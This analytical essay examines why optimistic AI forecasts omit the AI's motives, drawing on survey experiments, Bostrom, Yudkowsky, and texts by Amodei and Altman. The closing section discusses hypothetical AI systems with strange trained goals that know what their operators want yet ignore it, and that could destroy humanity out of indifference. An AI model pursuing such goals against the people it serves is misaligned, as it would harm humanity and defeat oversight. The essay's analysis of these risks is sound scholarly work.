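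Participants in Study 1a inferred that a smarter AI would be more moral than a stupid one, but they still rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI as less moral than an average person. It scored 3.49 out of 7 for morality, while the highly intelligent Tom scored 4.85. A forecaster would have to assume much more than this to predict that a smarter AI will spend years looking for a malaria cure.

The low starting point also makes the results on motivation harder to interpret. Someone may give a very stupid machine a low score for wanting to help because she thinks it can't want anything. If she raises the score when the machine becomes intelligent, she may partly mean that it can now have motives, rather than that they are good.

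### Being right for the wrong reason

The inference may work fairly well for the AI systems people use today. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety training. Similarly, a passenger who trusts an aircraft because it is freshly painted will usually be right if the airlines that repaint their aircraft also maintain the engines, but he will be wrong about an airline that spends money only on paint.

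In the same way, people who judge an AI by its intelligence could be badly wrong about a capable model released without safety training, or one from a company that had cut its safety work to keep up with competitors. Myers and Everett add that the belief that smarter AI is automatically safer could undermine itself, because voters and politicians who hold it have less reason to demand the work that has made AI safer so far.

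The participants were members of the British public responding to short descriptions, and most forecasters have thought about AI for much longer. Participants' self-reported familiarity with AI made little difference to the results. This is weak evidence that forecasters might make the same inference, because people can feel familiar with chatbots without having studied how developers train them. The experiments are better evidence about why readers might accept a forecast with no stated motive than about why someone would write one.

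### Imagining oneself in the machine's place

People may also anthropomorphize a machine by projecting their own wishes onto it. To illustrate this mistake about motives, Bostrom quotes an example from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. An alien with a completely different evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. Yudkowsky suggests that the artist never considered the alien's mind, because he saw attractiveness as a property of the woman herself.

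*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It, adds that the covers never showed men carrying off giant insects. The essay attributes the mistake to people's habit of predicting others by imagining what they would want in the same position, which works well only if the other mind is similar to theirs.

A forecaster could make the same mistake about malaria. When he thinks of a sick child, he wants someone to help, and the need for help seems to be part of the illness rather than his response to it. He may then assume that any mind able to help would want to, just as the artist assumed that any creature would want the woman, and leave the machine's motive unexplained because it seems obvious.

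This kind of guesswork may be even less reliable for an AI than for an alien. Bostrom points out that an alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young, while an artificial mind need not care about any of these. This is less true of language models, which learn from human writing and can pick up humanlike motives, but a forecaster who relies on that should say so.

Myers and Everett doubt that anthropomorphism fully explains their results, because greater intelligence sometimes affected ratings of the AI more than ratings of Tom. In Study 1b, it raised OmegaAI's morality score by 1.11 points and Tom's by 0.23. If participants were applying their beliefs about people to machines, one might expect the effects to be about the same size.

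But Tom started at 3.99 and OmegaAI at 2.43. Participants seem to have assumed that even a very unintelligent man would have some ordinary decency. They may have credited OmegaAI with some of the same decency once it seemed clever enough to resemble a person, though its final score of 3.54 was still below Tom's. Anthropomorphism could therefore explain much of the difference.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) gives limited support to the idea that people connect mind with morality. Participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, and they tended to attribute more moral agency to those they saw as having more mental agency. But a moral agent is something that can be at fault for what it does, as a burglar can, so this doesn't mean that participants thought the systems were good.

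The forecasts contain many human comparisons, such as Amodei's "smart employee" and "country of geniuses". These fit the explanation, but an author can use a comparison without being misled by it, and Amodei later imagined the same country with strange and alien motives. A better test would be to give readers two versions of one forecast, the first describing the AI as a brilliant scientist and the second as optimisation software. If readers of the first version were less likely to ask what the system wanted, the comparison would be affecting their judgement.

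### A good impression that spreads

Another possible cause is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one of someone's qualities improves people's opinion of the rest. In a 1977 experiment, students who saw a lecturer behave warmly liked his appearance and accent more than did students who saw the same man behave coldly. An AI's brilliance might similarly make people think well of its character.

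Myers and Everett argue that a halo effect can't be the whole explanation either, since a general good impression should raise all the ratings similarly. In the pilot with the autonomous agent, making OmegaAI more moral raised its intelligence score by 1.58 points, but making it more intelligent raised its morality score by only 0.44. Greater intelligence also affected ratings of moral competence more than ratings of moral motivation, and it often made the AI seem more dangerous, whereas a halo effect should have made it seem safer.

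These results count against a simple halo effect, but a good impression could still spread more easily to some qualities than to others. Myers and Everett mention earlier research in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when it came from technology that enhanced a human brain. The researchers suggest that people may have reacted this way because they dislike tampering with nature.

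### Setting alignment aside on purpose

An author may know that the forecast needs a motive but assume one to discuss something else. A writer interested in medicine, for example, may want to ask only how much a willing system could do.

If this explanation is right, the author will state the condition, keep to it, and treat the motive as a real question elsewhere. Amodei did all three, if one counts *The Adolescence of Technology*. He also explained in *Machines of Loving Grace* why he had previously written so little about the benefits of AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) recounts that he thought he could achieve more by focusing on risks, and that he didn't want to sound like a propagandist, a prophet or a science-fiction writer. These reasons concern his earlier silence about benefits, but they show that he chose his subject deliberately.

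Barkett is less impressed. Amodei distances himself from grandiose predictions, then predicts that the human lifespan will double and imagines a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Barkett suggests asking whether an author's reservations affect the argument, for instance by narrowing the claims that follow or introducing real alternatives, and concludes that Amodei's opening reservations don't.

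Amodei's forecast is easier to defend on alignment than Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay from September 2024, because Amodei's condition excludes unaligned systems. Barkett quotes Altman's general concession that the story won't be entirely positive and that people must work out how to navigate the risks. The concession doesn't show whether Altman assumes that the systems will want to help.

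### What "AI will cure diseases" leaves open

The wording of a forecast can also hide the missing motive. "The antibiotic will cure your infection" requires no motive in the antibiotic, because the patient takes it, while "The surgeon will remove your appendix" assumes that the surgeon has agreed to operate. "AI will cure diseases" can be read either way, and a reader who doesn't decide which is meant won't notice that the second reading requires the AI to have a reason to agree.

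*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines the language of 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors. In *The Intelligence Age*, for example, Altman writes that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Pérez-Urbina notes that "can" expresses only a possibility, but argues that the confident statement makes the improvement seem inevitable or very likely. The first half of the same sentence credits shared prosperity to AI's new abilities, which Pérez-Urbina reads as making people passive beneficiaries. Ten of the 14 texts both promise an almost utopian future and present technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress.

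This is one researcher's interpretation of the texts, and Pérez-Urbina didn't test how readers understood them. We also can't infer from a loosely worded sentence that its author was confused, since people often write "will" when they mean "will, if all goes well". The explanation would have better support if an author moved from "can" to "will" during an argument, as in the three-step one about medical research, and then relied on the second claim. An experiment could also have people read a forecast and ask them a week later whether they had read that AI could cure diseases or that it would.

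### Machines that people aim

An author who thinks of AI as a tool expects the people who use it to supply the motive, as Andreessen does when he denies that AI has goals. If this is why a forecast doesn't discuss the system's goals, we should expect it to discuss who will own the system, who will have access to it and what they will use it for. The explanation fits poorly with a forecast in which the system runs its own research for years, and Amodei explicitly contrasts his "virtual biologist" with a tool.

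The tool view can come from what If Anyone Builds It calls mechanomorphism, the mistake of assuming that AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. The essay's example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who told an interviewer in 1989 that a machine would always remain a tool to help the player and that no machine would ever beat him. He lost a match to Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue had no passion for chess, but it found moves that seemed creative to Kasparov by searching through an enormous number of positions. Someone who thinks that only a creature with feelings can pursue a goal may be making a similar mistake.

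Pérez-Urbina points out that calling technology neutral can also help its promoters, because they can then blame any harm on misuse. That may be true, but people often sincerely believe what is convenient for them. Showing that a particular author didn't believe the tool view would require evidence such as a private message in which they treated the system as an agent with its own goals.

### Who gains from optimism

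AI companies need investors, customers and lenient regulators, and a hopeful account of superintelligence may help them get all three. Critics of OpenAI made this point in April 2026, when the company published a policy paper proposing public wealth funds and shorter working weeks. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes the economist Lucia Velasco, who called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out" but didn't think that was a reason to dismiss the paper. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was harsher, calling the paper communications work that provided cover for "regulatory nihilism".

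Velasco points to an interest, and Leicht makes an accusation. Neither remark is evidence that anyone left AI's goals out of a forecast in order to protect a company.

Pérez-Urbina offers some evidence that optimism has grown along with the commercial stakes. The study scored each text by counting the sentences that showed great faith in technology or brushed concerns aside, then subtracting those that showed doubt or took concerns seriously. Five of the seven authors scored higher in the later of their two texts, and the highest scores came after the launch of ChatGPT, when investment and competition were increasing. But AI was also improving quickly, which would make a sincere optimist more optimistic. The study includes only two texts per author, and Pérez-Urbina warns that differences between them may reflect the audience or occasion rather than a change of conviction.

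Barkett accepts that the essays by Altman and Amodei can be read as signals to investors and regulators, but thinks this reading is incomplete. Altman and Amodei are competitors with different attitudes to risk, yet they made much the same rhetorical moves, which Barkett attributes partly to their companies' position. Barkett writes that the contrast between Amodei's modest opening and his sweeping predictions is "not evidence of bad faith". The comparison would be more informative if it included forecasters with no AI company to promote, such as I. J. Good, whose 1962 prediction about medicine was also unconditional.

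A commercial interest in optimism wouldn't clearly lead forecasters to leave out an AI's motives. A company that wanted to reassure the public would benefit from a convincing explanation of why its systems would care about people. Perhaps forecasters say so little because nobody has a complete explanation. Showing that commercial interest caused an omission would require evidence such as a draft from which an editor cut a passage about AI's goals because it might worry investors. Without such evidence, researchers could compare many forecasts on the same subject by people with and without a financial stake.

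For most of the well-known forecasts, deliberate assumption is the best-supported explanation, because their authors state the condition. Andreessen's words support the tool view. For Kurzweil's prediction that hunger and poverty "will be solved", we can't tell from the sentence alone which explanation is right. More than one explanation can apply to the same forecast. An author may assume alignment on purpose, and readers who expect intelligent machines to be good may then forget the assumption. In much the same way, other people quoted Good's sentence about the last invention without its condition, although nobody has shown why they left it out.

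### Disasters without a motive

Accounts of disaster can leave out the motive for similar reasons. Someone might predict that AI systems will resent working without pay and take revenge on humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI is likely to destroy humanity, but they reject this argument in If Anyone Builds It because a machine can be highly intelligent without anything like human resentment. Someone who predicts revenge has imagined how a person would feel in the machine's place, as an optimist may do when he assumes that it will pity the sick.

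The essay also rejects a story in which AI pursues a task until it wipes people out, without realising that they wanted something else. A system good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to know and not care, because training will have given it strange goals of its own. Whether or not they are right about training, they do explain where the motive would come from.

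Pessimists can also assume a motive on purpose, as Bostrom did with the paperclip maximiser. Anyone who cites it as a prediction leaves out its assumption, and anyone who cites *Machines of Loving Grace* as proof that AI will cure most diseases makes the same mistake. Pessimists may also gain from their forecasts, since warnings can sell books and attract donations, but showing that this influenced what they wrote would require the same kind of evidence.

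Familiar stories about hostile machines may make indifference harder to notice. Myers and Everett suggest that people mainly see danger in an agent that wants to hurt them, and point out that a highly competent AI could be dangerous without that wish. A reader who looked only for malice would find none in a machine that calculated digits of pi, and might not ask what the machine would do with the farmland.
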